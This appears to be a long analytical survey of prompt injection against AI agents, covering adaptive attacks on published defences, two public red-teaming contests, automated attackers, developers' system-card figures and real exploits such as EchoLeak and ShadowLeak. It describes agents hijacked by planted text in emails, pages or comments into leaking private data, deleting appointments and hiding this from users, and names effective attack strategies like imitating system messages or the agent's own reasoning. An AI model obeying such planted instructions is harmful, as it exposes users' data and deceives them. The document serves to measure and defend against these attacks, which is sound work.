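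| Defence around the model | Llama-3.3-70B | Meta-SecAlign-70B | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, static attack | 35% | 5% | 0% | 30% |
| None | 100% | 96% | 75% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 99% | 47% | 99% |
| Sandwiching | 100% | 99% | 69% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 99% | 95% | 75% | 94% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 94% | 94% | 81% | 90% |
| Model Armor (Google's filter) | 82% | 82% | 56% | 90% |
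| PIGuard | 61% | 64% | 49% | 71% |
| MELON | 95% | 84% | 71% | 89% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted every static attack, but the search succeeded against it in three quarters of cases. PIGuard did best among the outside defences, but it cut Gemini's benign utility from 74% to 39%. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request, and its protection depends partly on the attacker not knowing this. In one test, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without this knowledge and 95% with it, because it found injections that took effect only in the real run.

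Nasr and colleagues say that the defences based on prompting made models no more robust, which is true of three of the models in the table. But Spotlighting cut the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, or by about 22 cases out of 80. The drop is too large to be sampling error, although the search ran only once per case and its results vary a lot between runs.

The study left out defences like CaMeL, which plan the agent's actions before it reads untrusted text, because the attack would be guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen cases. Its finding that 12 defences fail against strong attackers therefore doesn't cover every kind of defence.

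### What was left of the trained defences

The reinforcement learning attacker beat StruQ in every case tested, using StruQ's own goal of making the model print a particular phrase. It succeeded mostly by imitating system-level instructions. StruQ's filter can't remove text that merely reads like a system message, so it doesn't prevent what Ye and colleagues call role confusion. The attacker also beat Circuit Breakers in every case.

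Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of about 2% on AgentDojo, but the search attack raised it to 96%. Meta-SecAlign-70B is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.3-70B, so the first two columns of the table compare the model before and after fine-tuning, as tested by outsiders. Training cut the success rate of static attacks from 35% to 5%, but it cut that of the search attack only from 100% to 96%, a difference of about three cases. The median number of queries before the first success rose from 14 to 37, so training made attacks somewhat slower to find but hardly ever prevented them.

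Nasr and colleagues blame the training data. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign both train on attacks prepared in advance, an approach that had already failed for image classifiers. Those classifiers became meaningfully robust only when training searched for new attacks against the model as it learned. SecPO, IH-Challenge and GPT-Red's self-play all do something like this, but none of them was among the 12 defences. Data Sentinel was one of the 12, and its detector did train against attacks optimised to fool it. The reinforcement learning attacker still made the protected model do the wrong task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. Training against an adaptive attacker evidently does not guarantee robustness, especially if later attackers are stronger.

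GPT-5 Mini resisted attacks better than Meta-SecAlign. Attacks on it succeeded 75% of the time, with a median of 58 queries, and Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise that rate too. The comparison can't show that OpenAI's training was better, because the two models differ in many other ways.

### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues could compare the search with the human contestants on 29 combinations of model, defence and task. The search succeeded on 69% of them, while for each combination at least one person succeeded. This comparison overstates the human advantage, because up to several hundred people attempted each combination and the search had only one run. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

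The same contest shows why success rates per attempt are a poor way to compare defences. In one pair of challenges, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 23.8% succeeded when PromptGuard protected it. In another pair, the rate was 12.8% without the Protect AI detector and 32.5% with it. A detector that only blocks text should not make an agent easier to hijack, so it is more likely that different people attacked the two versions, or that attackers had learned from one before trying the other.

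### Two public contests

Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran two much larger contests in 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second. OpenAI later used the second contest's scenarios to test GPT-Red.

| | Agent red-teaming challenge | Indirect injection contest |
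|---|---|---|
| Dates | 8 March to 6 April 2025 | Three weeks in late 2025 |
| Entrants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attacks allowed | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |

In the first contest, entrants tried to make agents break their own rules. In one scenario, they placed text in the description of a local event to try to make a calendar assistant delete all the user's appointments. In another, they tried to make an agent acting as a medical clerk reveal a different patient's records in a chat. Entrants saw only made-up names for the models. Programs and language models judged the attacks, and staff at the UK AI Security Institute settled disputed cases.

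Attacks succeeded against every model in every scenario at least once. Measured by user session, which could contain several attempts, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. The gap was largest for forbidden actions, at 36.8% against 4.2%. For leaks of confidential information, the rates were 29.8% and 7.8%. This suggests that models were worse at resisting instructions in tool results than instructions from a user, although the two kinds of attack used different scenarios, so some of the gap may come from easier goals. Anthropic's Claude models were the most robust.

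Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. A single attack per scenario succeeded in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, most models failed in nearly all of them. Some of the original successes were questionable. In one scenario, entrants had to make the agent write in French, which its rules prohibited, and one entrant passed the automatic judge by having the agent repeat "week-end" 100 times. The researchers used a stricter judge when choosing attacks to replay.

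### Attacks that the user doesn't notice

The second contest is more relevant to agents with access to a user's data. The attacker could change only part of one outside source, such as an email, a file in a code repository or an advertisement on a web page. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a specific harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign that anything was wrong. In one scenario, the agent was supposed to find urgent messages, and the attacker tried to make it mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

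Of the models whose attack success rates Dziemian and colleagues give in their text, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5% of attempts, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K2 at 4.8%. Anthropic's models had much lower rates, at 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5 models were also well below most of the others. Attacks worked more often on agents using ordinary tools (4.8%) than on those operating a screen (3.1%) or writing code (2.5%).

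These figures understate how often the agents did what the attacker wanted, because an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid it from the user. Telling the user afterwards helps only a little if the agent has already emailed their tax documents to a stranger. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final answer met the other conditions in 53% of those. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of harmful actions met the other conditions, which implies that it carried out the action in about 2% of attempts, four times its official rate.

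Persistence helped attackers less than the formula for independent attempts predicts. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of 324 in each of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded in about 80% of the scenarios. They succeeded in 13 of the 37, or 35%. Against Gemini, they succeeded in all 37. Opus's low rate per attempt is therefore an average over scenarios that nobody broke and a smaller number that attackers could break repeatedly.

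Meta-SecAlign-70B was also in the contest. Afterwards, Dziemian and colleagues collected up to nine successful attacks per model in each scenario, including 217 on Meta-SecAlign and 44 on Opus 4.5. Meta-SecAlign cannot read images, so it could take part in at most 33 scenarios, and people must have broken it in at least 25 of them to produce 217 attacks. This supports the result from the search attack that Meta-SecAlign's training does little against attackers who adapt.

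### Which attacks carry over to other models

Dziemian and colleagues replayed all 2,679 attacks on the 13 models and two others. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model in the contest. Attacks developed against Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, succeeded 25–64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, but only 1% of the time on Sonnet and 0% on Opus. In the first contest, Zou and colleagues had also found that attacks transferred better from robust models to vulnerable ones than the other way around, and that models from the same company tended to share weaknesses.

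Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack able to overcome strong safety training exploits something basic about how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation, that the attacks came from different scenarios, may account for part of the pattern. The attacks on Opus came only from scenarios in which someone had broken it, and those were probably easier for attackers. The attacks on Qwen came from a wider range, including scenarios in which Opus never failed. Comparing transfer within the same scenarios would separate the two explanations.

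Some attacks also worked in many situations with only a few words changed. One person contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. These attacks described the agent's situation as a simulation and included fake controls for it. Attacks that imitated the agent's own reasoning succeeded in 4.3% of attempts, the highest rate among the 27 strategies the researchers identified. GPT-Red also found this strategy, so the strategy seems to exploit a weakness that different kinds of attackers can easily discover.

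### Whether larger and newer models do better

In the first contest, robustness had little connection with a model's size, release date or score on the GPQA science questions. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and scored better on tests of ability, but its robustness had not improved correspondingly. Letting models reason for longer did not consistently help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became slightly more robust with reasoning switched on, while o3-mini gained almost nothing.

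The second contest gave a similar result. The correlation between GPQA score and attack success rate was −0.31, so more capable models tended to resist attacks slightly better, but with only 13 models this could easily be chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, yet attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. Among Anthropic's models, the larger ones were more robust. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the developer's training matters more than general ability. This is plausible and fits the evidence from controlled experiments, but a contest can't isolate the effect of training because the companies' models differ in many other ways.

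Newer models may be improving faster than these correlations suggest. When the researchers replayed the collected attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But this comparison favors the newer model, because 344 of the attacks were collected because they had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nobody had a chance to adapt the attacks to Gemini 3 Pro.

### Automated attackers in 2026

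Contests are expensive and slow, so several groups have tried to automate the search for attacks. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr adapted two jailbreaking methods, GCG and TAP, to agents with tools. Their version of GCG is designed to make the agent say that it will carry out the attacker's goal. They tested both on 80 pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDojo.

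On Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%, even though GCG had full access to the model's weights. TAP worked better when a more capable model wrote its injections, unless that model's safety training made it refuse. Against GPT-5, TAP's success rate was about 5%, though it succeeded at least once in 30% of cases over four attempts. If both figures counted the same attempts, the second could be at most 20%, so they must measure success somewhat differently. Attacks optimised on the small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. To break a leading model, an attacker apparently has to practise on that model or a similarly robust one.

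*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents PIMiner, an attack system designed to reuse what it learns from earlier attempts. It keeps a written library of strategies. Each entry records which models and tasks a strategy suits, gives examples and lists known failures. For a new case, one language model picks the most relevant strategies and another uses them to write an injection, revising it after each failure. PIMiner updates the library after finishing a set of cases. It doesn't train any model's weights, whereas RL-Hammer and PISmith may need tens of thousands of queries to train an attacker.

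With a budget of about ten attempts per case, PIMiner had these results on scenarios from the indirect injection contest and on AgentDojo:

| Target model | Contest scenarios (21 cases) | AgentDojo (30 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.2% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 40.0% |

The samples are small (42.9% is nine of 21 cases), but nine successes in at most 210 attempts is a rate of at least 4.3% per attempt, compared with 1.0% for human contestants attacking the same model. The contestants also had to hide the attack, but without that requirement their rate would still have been only about 2.7%. The contest averages include attempts by many unskilled people, so they can be well below a good attacker's success rate.

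Other systems look for weaknesses that fixed test cases might miss. MUZZLE, which attacks web agents automatically, found 37 new attacks on four web applications, though this count is not a success rate. *ContextLure* (2026) describes an attack that takes details from earlier, harmless conversation between the user and the agent, such as an unfinished task, and presents them as a reason for the unauthorised action. The conversations are simulations based on public customer-service dialogues, and the model that writes them isn't given the attacker's goal, so it can't plant convenient details. The attacker gets one injection per case. This kind of attack would be especially hard to detect for a defence that looks for text unrelated to the user's task, although an outside attacker would first need to learn what the user and the agent had discussed.

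### How many attempts are realistic?

Real attackers work under worse conditions than the attackers in these tests. Someone who attacks an agent by emailing its user usually can't see the conversation, doesn't know what the user will ask for and may never find out whether the attack worked. Contestants knew all of this and could try again without penalty. They also attacked models without the filters that companies put around their products, because Gray Swan had asked the companies to switch them off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, rather than an estimate of how often attacks happen.

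Nasr and colleagues deliberately place no practical limit on the attacker's computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computation it takes to break. They argue that a defence doesn't offer real security if someone can beat it with a day of computing on ordinary hardware. The objection about computing power also matters less for defences such as Meta-SecAlign, where their median successful search took 37 queries, a number almost any attacker could make.

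The objection is stronger for a model like Opus 4.5, against which contestants needed about 200 attempts per success even with full knowledge of the conversation. But an attacker can make those attempts on their own account, using a similar inbox, and send victims only the version that works. Suppose finding a good injection takes 1,000 attempts and it then works half the time. If the attacker sends it to 10,000 people whose agents face the same situation, it will hijack about 5,000 of those agents, or five for every practice attempt.

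The assumption about how often a saved attack works again roughly matches the contest results. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half succeeded. The assumption that all 10,000 agents face the same situation is less realistic, because the replays used exactly the same conversation, while real users have different requests, tools and emails. The group of attacks that worked in 21 scenarios shows that some injections need little adaptation, and Hofer and colleagues found that injections optimised over many tasks also worked on new ones. But both results involve models that are easier to attack than the best ones. A company may also notice a large campaign and block the injection or train against it before it reaches everyone.

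The attacker's budget matters most when the target is a particular person in an unusual situation, and least when many people make a common request, such as summarising an inbox, and encounter the same text. A reasonable test would report the attacker's success at several budgets, both when the attacker knows the user's request and when they don't, rather than treat one budget as the realistic one.

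### What a contest leaves out

The expected number of successful attacks on a product depends on how many malicious texts its agents read and what share of those texts work. Contests provide evidence only about the share that work, under conditions that favour the attacker. Because contestants submit attacks for prize money, their submissions don't show how many malicious texts agents read in ordinary use. A model with a 0.5% attack success rate could cause more harm than one with an 8.5% rate if many more people used it to read untrusted material.

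The 50 most active people in the second contest accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the results partly reflect which models and scenarios they chose. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relationship with the success rate, so the ranking of models is less likely to be accidental. But the ranking doesn't account for utility under attack, so a model that stopped working whenever it encountered something suspicious would rank well.

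Any ranking soon goes out of date as well. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, Gray Swan repeated the indirect injection contest several times in 2026, most recently in August. Gray Swan has also organised a three-week bug bounty in which people attack agents in the software that companies use to run them. These attacks would have to get past more than the model's training, which should make the results a better guide to what a skilled attacker could do to a real product.

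## Developers' figures and recorded attacks on deployed agents

Contests usually test a model without the filters used in a product. Developers can test the whole product with its safeguards on or off, and some publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. But developers choose the tests, and they replace a test once their models pass it. Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures, which changed substantially when the company switched to stronger attackers.

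### Claude in the browser

In August 2025, Anthropic began a pilot of a Chrome extension that lets its model Claude click and type in the user's browser. When Claude acted without asking for approval, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time, and Anthropic cut this to 11.2% by adding safeguards. For browser-specific attacks, such as instructions in invisible form fields, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*.

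In a November 2025 post, Anthropic described how it trains Claude itself to resist prompt injection. During reinforcement learning, Claude works with simulated web content that contains planted instructions and earns a reward when it identifies them and refuses to comply. The post doesn't say whether the reward also depends on finishing the user's task. Anthropic then tested four models with an automated attacker that combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The figures are shares of the attacks each model encountered.

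| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Training can directly affect only the first column. Opus 4.5 did better in that column than the other models, but injection training was not the only difference between them. The new safeguards cut every model's attack success rate by at least 80%, so most of the progress from 13.8% to 1.4% came from software around the model. Anthropic warned that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk.

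These safeguards were much less effective against better attacks. In 2026, Anthropic switched to attacks written by professional red-teamers. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, these succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 without safeguards and 16.7% of the time with the strongest safeguards from November 2025. The two tests differ in other ways, including the grading and whether the model reasoned at length before acting. But the contrast is large, probably because a classifier that has learned to spot familiar techniques does well against an attacker that recombines them and less well against people who invent new ones.

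Anthropic retired the older test because Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, all from 2026, resisted every attack in it even without safeguards. On the newer test, attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time against Opus 5 without safeguards. Anthropic says it trains Claude on a library of attacks from its own automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. Any attack that works on a current model goes into the library for the next one.

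The extension now has two layers of protection around the model. When Claude opens an email or a page, a classifier that Anthropic calls a probe scans the text first. If the probe detects a likely injection, Claude receives a warning to treat the text with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user. After Claude chooses an action, a second classifier compares it with the user's request and blocks it if the two don't match. If the probe missed the malicious email in the tax example, the second classifier could still stop Claude from forwarding the documents. With both layers on, no attack in the newer test succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5.

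### Three kinds of work

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in coding, computer use and browser use. In coding and computer use, the attacker was Shade, an automated system from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers, and it had 200 attempts per scenario. In browser use, the attacks came from professional red-teamers, with ten attempts per scenario. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one did. Both models reasoned before acting. "Safeguards" means probes alone for coding and computer use, and both classifiers for browser use.

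| Work | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 4.8, safeguards | Opus 5, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browser | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

Opus 5 resisted attacks far better than Opus 4.8 in every setting, with or without safeguards. The bracketed figures are more useful for judging its safety. A single attempt on Opus 5 in a coding scenario succeeded about one time in 180, but an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in a third of the scenarios.

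Part of the improvement may come from how Anthropic chose the attacks. Shade practised the coding scenarios against earlier models and then attacked Opus 5 without adapting to it. The browser attacks came from tests on Opus 4.7, according to a later Anthropic system card. Like OpenAI's tests on saved attacks, this method tends to exaggerate progress. But it can't fully explain the browser results, because the same attacks still succeeded about 30% of the time against Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, both newer than Opus 4.7.

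Resistance does not rise steadily from one release to the next. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had an attack success rate of 5.9% in browser tests for the Opus 4.8 card, VentureBeat reports, while its successor, Mythos 5, had a rate of 29.7% in the tests for the Opus 5 card. Sonnet 5, from Anthropic's mid-sized line, had the lowest rate, at 0.93%, although Anthropic's larger models were more robust in the 2025 contest.

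Attack success also depends heavily on the kind of work the agent does, so a developer that publishes only its best result can make a vulnerable model look immune. In tests of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports that attacks in a constrained coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

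Anthropic's tables don't include utility under attack. A classifier that blocks a suspicious action protects the user's data but may leave the task unfinished, as the detectors in He and colleagues' tests often did.

### A stronger attacker in September

In September 2026, Gray Swan made a stronger version of Shade for coding, with more training and more varied attacks. Anthropic published the results in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1. (Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards.) Both versions of Shade attacked the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The table shows success rates per attempt for models that reasoned before acting.

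| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Earlier attacker, probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from under 3% to over 90%, although neither the model nor the scenarios had changed. Even with probes, the stronger attacker eventually succeeded against Opus 5 in all 40 scenarios. Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern in published defences, and here a developer reports it in its own leading commercial model.

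Anthropic considers the test a useful stress test but doesn't think it represents the attacks it expects in practice. Shade trained on the same scenarios it was tested on, which real attackers usually can't do. Its success rate on unfamiliar scenarios could be much lower, but the test doesn't measure that. Gray Swan could measure it by leaving some scenarios out of Shade's training. Anthropic plans to use the stronger attacker as its main coding test from now on.

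Probes stopped about four fifths of the stronger attacker's otherwise successful attacks on Opus 5 but only a fifth of those on Sonnet 5. One possible reason is that probes miss the same attacks that Sonnet 5 misses. If so, the two defences overlap, and developers can't estimate their joint effect by multiplying their separate success rates.

### One safeguard undermining another

The Fable 5.1 results also showed that Anthropic's safety classifiers can make prompt injection easier. These classifiers look for requests about hacking or biological weapons, and when one is triggered, an earlier model, Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5.1. Planted instructions in coding tasks often triggered the hacking classifier, so the system handed the task to a model that was easier to hijack.

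In tests of Fable 5.1 with the earlier version of Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and 9.77% of the attacks on those requests succeeded. None succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. With the stronger version, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests. Some attacks on those succeeded, but none did on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact.

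Fable 5.1's perfect record may overstate its robustness, because the classifier diverted the requests that looked most like cyberattacks before the model saw them, and these may have included the most effective injections. To find out how robust the model is, Anthropic would have to run the same attacks with the fallback switched off. It no longer allows outside testers to do this, because its newer models are so good at hacking.

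The fallback also appears to explain why Opus 5's rate against the earlier attacker was 0.56% in July and 2.68% in September. Opus 4.8 served 57% of Opus 5's requests in the September test. At the same time, Anthropic corrected earlier cards that had labelled some runs of Claude 5 models "without thinking". A changed default setting had allowed the models to reason in those runs.

### OpenAI's figures after GPT-5.6

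OpenAI has published less detail. Its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covered injections only in connected services and used known attacks, as VentureBeat points out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, calls the new model significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no figures; those are in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

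OpenAI continued to train against GPT-Red's attacks and test with them. The share of indirect injections resisted rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections. OpenAI has dropped its older tests on connected services and search results because recent models nearly always pass them.

In the first improvement, the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18. On a Gray Swan benchmark built from attacks that people wrote in contests, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor of about three. The two rates measure different things, but the large difference between the improvements suggests that training on GPT-Red's attacks works best against attacks of that kind. The Gray Swan test also used a version of Astra with safeguards on, so some of the smaller gain may not come from training.

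A third test in the system card shows that a model with a high score on one test can still fail often in a new situation. OpenAI gave an agent a browser with no internet connection but with access to a simulated message board, where messages encouraged it to disclose private information, promise favours or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, despite scoring 96% on GPT-Red's indirect injections. Astra never followed them, although it interacted with the board in 27% of runs. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% doesn't estimate how often Sol would fail in ordinary use. The messages also seemed to come from other agents, and agents may treat such messages differently from web page text.

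### Why the companies' rates can't be ranked

Gray Swan benchmark results from different companies' reports may not be comparable, even though the benchmark uses one set of attacks on everyone's models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time in Anthropic's July report and 27.0% of the time in OpenAI's September report.

The main reason is probably that the benchmark had changed. It builds on the contest that Dziemian and colleagues described, and Gray Swan adds new attacks from later contests. The July version had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The September versions had about 1,800 attacks, and Anthropic lists 37 scenarios for its version. Opus 5's rate rose too, from 2.0% to 4.8%. Astra's 8.5% isn't directly comparable with the July report's 5.9% for Sonnet 5, because the sets of attacks were different.

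The two September reports are closer to a real comparison. Anthropic reports an attack success rate within 15 attempts of 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company in its comparison. But Anthropic ran its own models with classifiers for cyber and biology misuse and without protections specific to injection, while OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on. Anthropic also couldn't be sure which safeguards the other companies' models had. Models used in the contests tend to do worse because contestants tailored attacks to them, so Anthropic now leaves those models out of its comparison.

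Claude models have led both this benchmark and the earlier contests by a wide margin, so their advantage against this type of attack is probably real. But the benchmark is a poor guide to how they would fare against other attackers. Opus 5 failed within 15 attempts 4.8% of the time on the benchmark, but Shade, a stronger attacker, succeeded against it on 91% of single attempts. Opus 4.5 had also beaten its rivals on a Gray Swan test in November 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded against it 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

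Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini* (2025) describes adversarial fine-tuning of Gemini models to resist prompt injection, and tests with adaptive attacks. The results can't be ranked against Anthropic's or OpenAI's either, because each company used its own attackers and scenarios.

### Attacks on products in use

Security researchers have repeatedly shown that prompt injection can extract private data from products on the market. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to an organisation's emails and files. One malicious email could make Copilot leak this data without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. The leak depended on software automatically loading an image from a web address that contained the data, and a company can prevent such loading without retraining the model.

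In August 2025, Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated an attack on Perplexity's Comet. When the user asked for a summary of a Reddit page, instructions hidden in a comment made the agent reveal the user's email address and a one-time login code from their inbox. Brave later found Perplexity's fix to be incomplete. In September, the company Radware disclosed ShadowLeak, a flaw that OpenAI had already fixed. An email could make ChatGPT's deep research agent send personal details from a connected Gmail account to an attacker. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's side could not detect the leak.

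All three products met the conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta. Researchers carried out the attacks as demonstrations, which show that such attacks were possible but not how many people lost data. Zenity Labs' *Hardening OpenAI's Atlas* cites two more demonstrations from the 2025 Black Hat security conference, AgentFlayer and Invitation Is All You Need, in which text alone compromised an agent.

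OpenAI was the first to find the flaw in Atlas shown by the resignation email. In its demonstration, the updated agent detected the planted instructions, but OpenAI doesn't say whether this was due to the retrained model or the stronger safeguards around it. This matters because the two kinds of fix have different limits. Blocking a route by which data can leave stops every attack that uses that route, however persuasive, but leaves other routes open. Retraining may help whichever route an attack uses, but only if the attack resembles those in the training data.

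Developers know more than outsiders about real attacks. OpenAI says it looks for attacks across its products and can feed the techniques it finds into its training loop, and Anthropic includes attacks from real-world monitoring in its attack library. Neither company reports in its post how many attacks it has found. Without these counts, outsiders can't tell whether a lower attack success rate in tests corresponds to less harm.

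### Limited access, confirmations and narrow requests

To limit the damage from prompt injection, OpenAI advises Atlas users to let the agent browse logged out when a task doesn't need an account, check confirmation requests carefully, and give specific instructions.

An agent that browses logged out can't read the user's email or spend their money, so a successful attack gains little. If the task needs an account, OpenAI suggests logging in only to the sites it requires. Before a consequential action, such as making a purchase or sending an email, the agent asks the user to confirm. The user is supposed to check that the action is right and that the information in it is appropriate to share in that context, which amounts to a judgment about contextual integrity.

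OpenAI warns against prompts such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because wide latitude makes it easier for hidden content to influence the agent. Training can't easily solve this problem. An email saying that someone needs the tax documents doesn't obviously conflict with such a broad request, so a model trained on the instruction hierarchy may act on it. OpenAI says that specific requests make attacks harder but don't eliminate the risk.

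Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, agrees that all three recommendations make sense but objects to relying on them. Many of the tasks that make a browser agent worth using, such as handling email, support tickets or banking, require the user to log in. Zenity Labs argues that the advice shifts responsibility to users, who will usually choose convenience and often don't know that prompt injection exists.

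Zenity's example of a safe, narrow request is to read only the emails from one sender, summarise them, and not reply, click links or do anything else. Few people would think to write this. Zenity adds that a vague request is risky even without an attacker, because the agent may treat a colleague's ordinary email as an instruction.

This is a fair criticism of the advice as a defence for the general public, though it doesn't show that the advice is wrong. OpenAI presents it as an addition to training and other safeguards, and a careful user can follow it today, while better training may take years. The stronger point is that products could build in these precautions, so that users could make the safe choice without knowing about prompt injection. A product could start each task logged out and request access to one site at a time, or turn a vague request into a list of permitted actions for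 the user to approve.

Zenity has several doubts about asking users to confirm an agent's actions. In Zenity's tests, the Atlas agent sometimes asked before opening a link in a page and sometimes didn't. People who see many such requests also tend to approve them automatically. An attacker might even influence the request itself, so that the user approves something that sounds harmless while the agent does something else. Zenity said it had explored scenarios like this, but its post contains no results.

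One would expect inconsistent confirmations if the model decides when to ask. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, which is a set of written instructions about when they must stop and get approval. It tested the policy's effect in simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. These features, rather than planted text, made the tasks difficult, so the results concern mistakes, not attacks. They show how often each type of unwanted outcome occurred.

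| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy prevented most of Sol's unauthorised transactions but only about a third of its data leaks, and it had no measurable effect on Astra's. A purchase has one obvious point to stop and ask the user, but a leak may happen partway through a message or form that seems routine, and an agent that doesn't realise it is disclosing something private has no reason to ask. Astra without the policy did better than Sol with it, which suggests that changes to the model mattered more than the policy. OpenAI doesn't say how often the agent interrupted its user, so it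 is unclear how disruptive the policy was.

A policy of this kind may also fail when it is most needed, because the model itself determines whether an action calls for confirmation. If planted text has led the model to treat sending the tax documents as part of the task, it may send them without confirmation. Ordinary software that intercepts every outgoing email doesn't have this weakness, but it would interrupt the user far more often.

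Anthropic has gradually come to rely less on users to approve Claude's actions. In the 2025 pilot, users chose which sites Claude could visit and had to approve risky actions such as publishing, buying or sharing personal data, while Anthropic blocked some categories of site, including financial services. Willison called this the most open-eyed approach he had seen but still expected it to fail, because he didn't think ordinary users could make good decisions about these risks. In the current version of the extension, a classifier approves the actions it labels safe, and users can switch this off to approve actions themselves.

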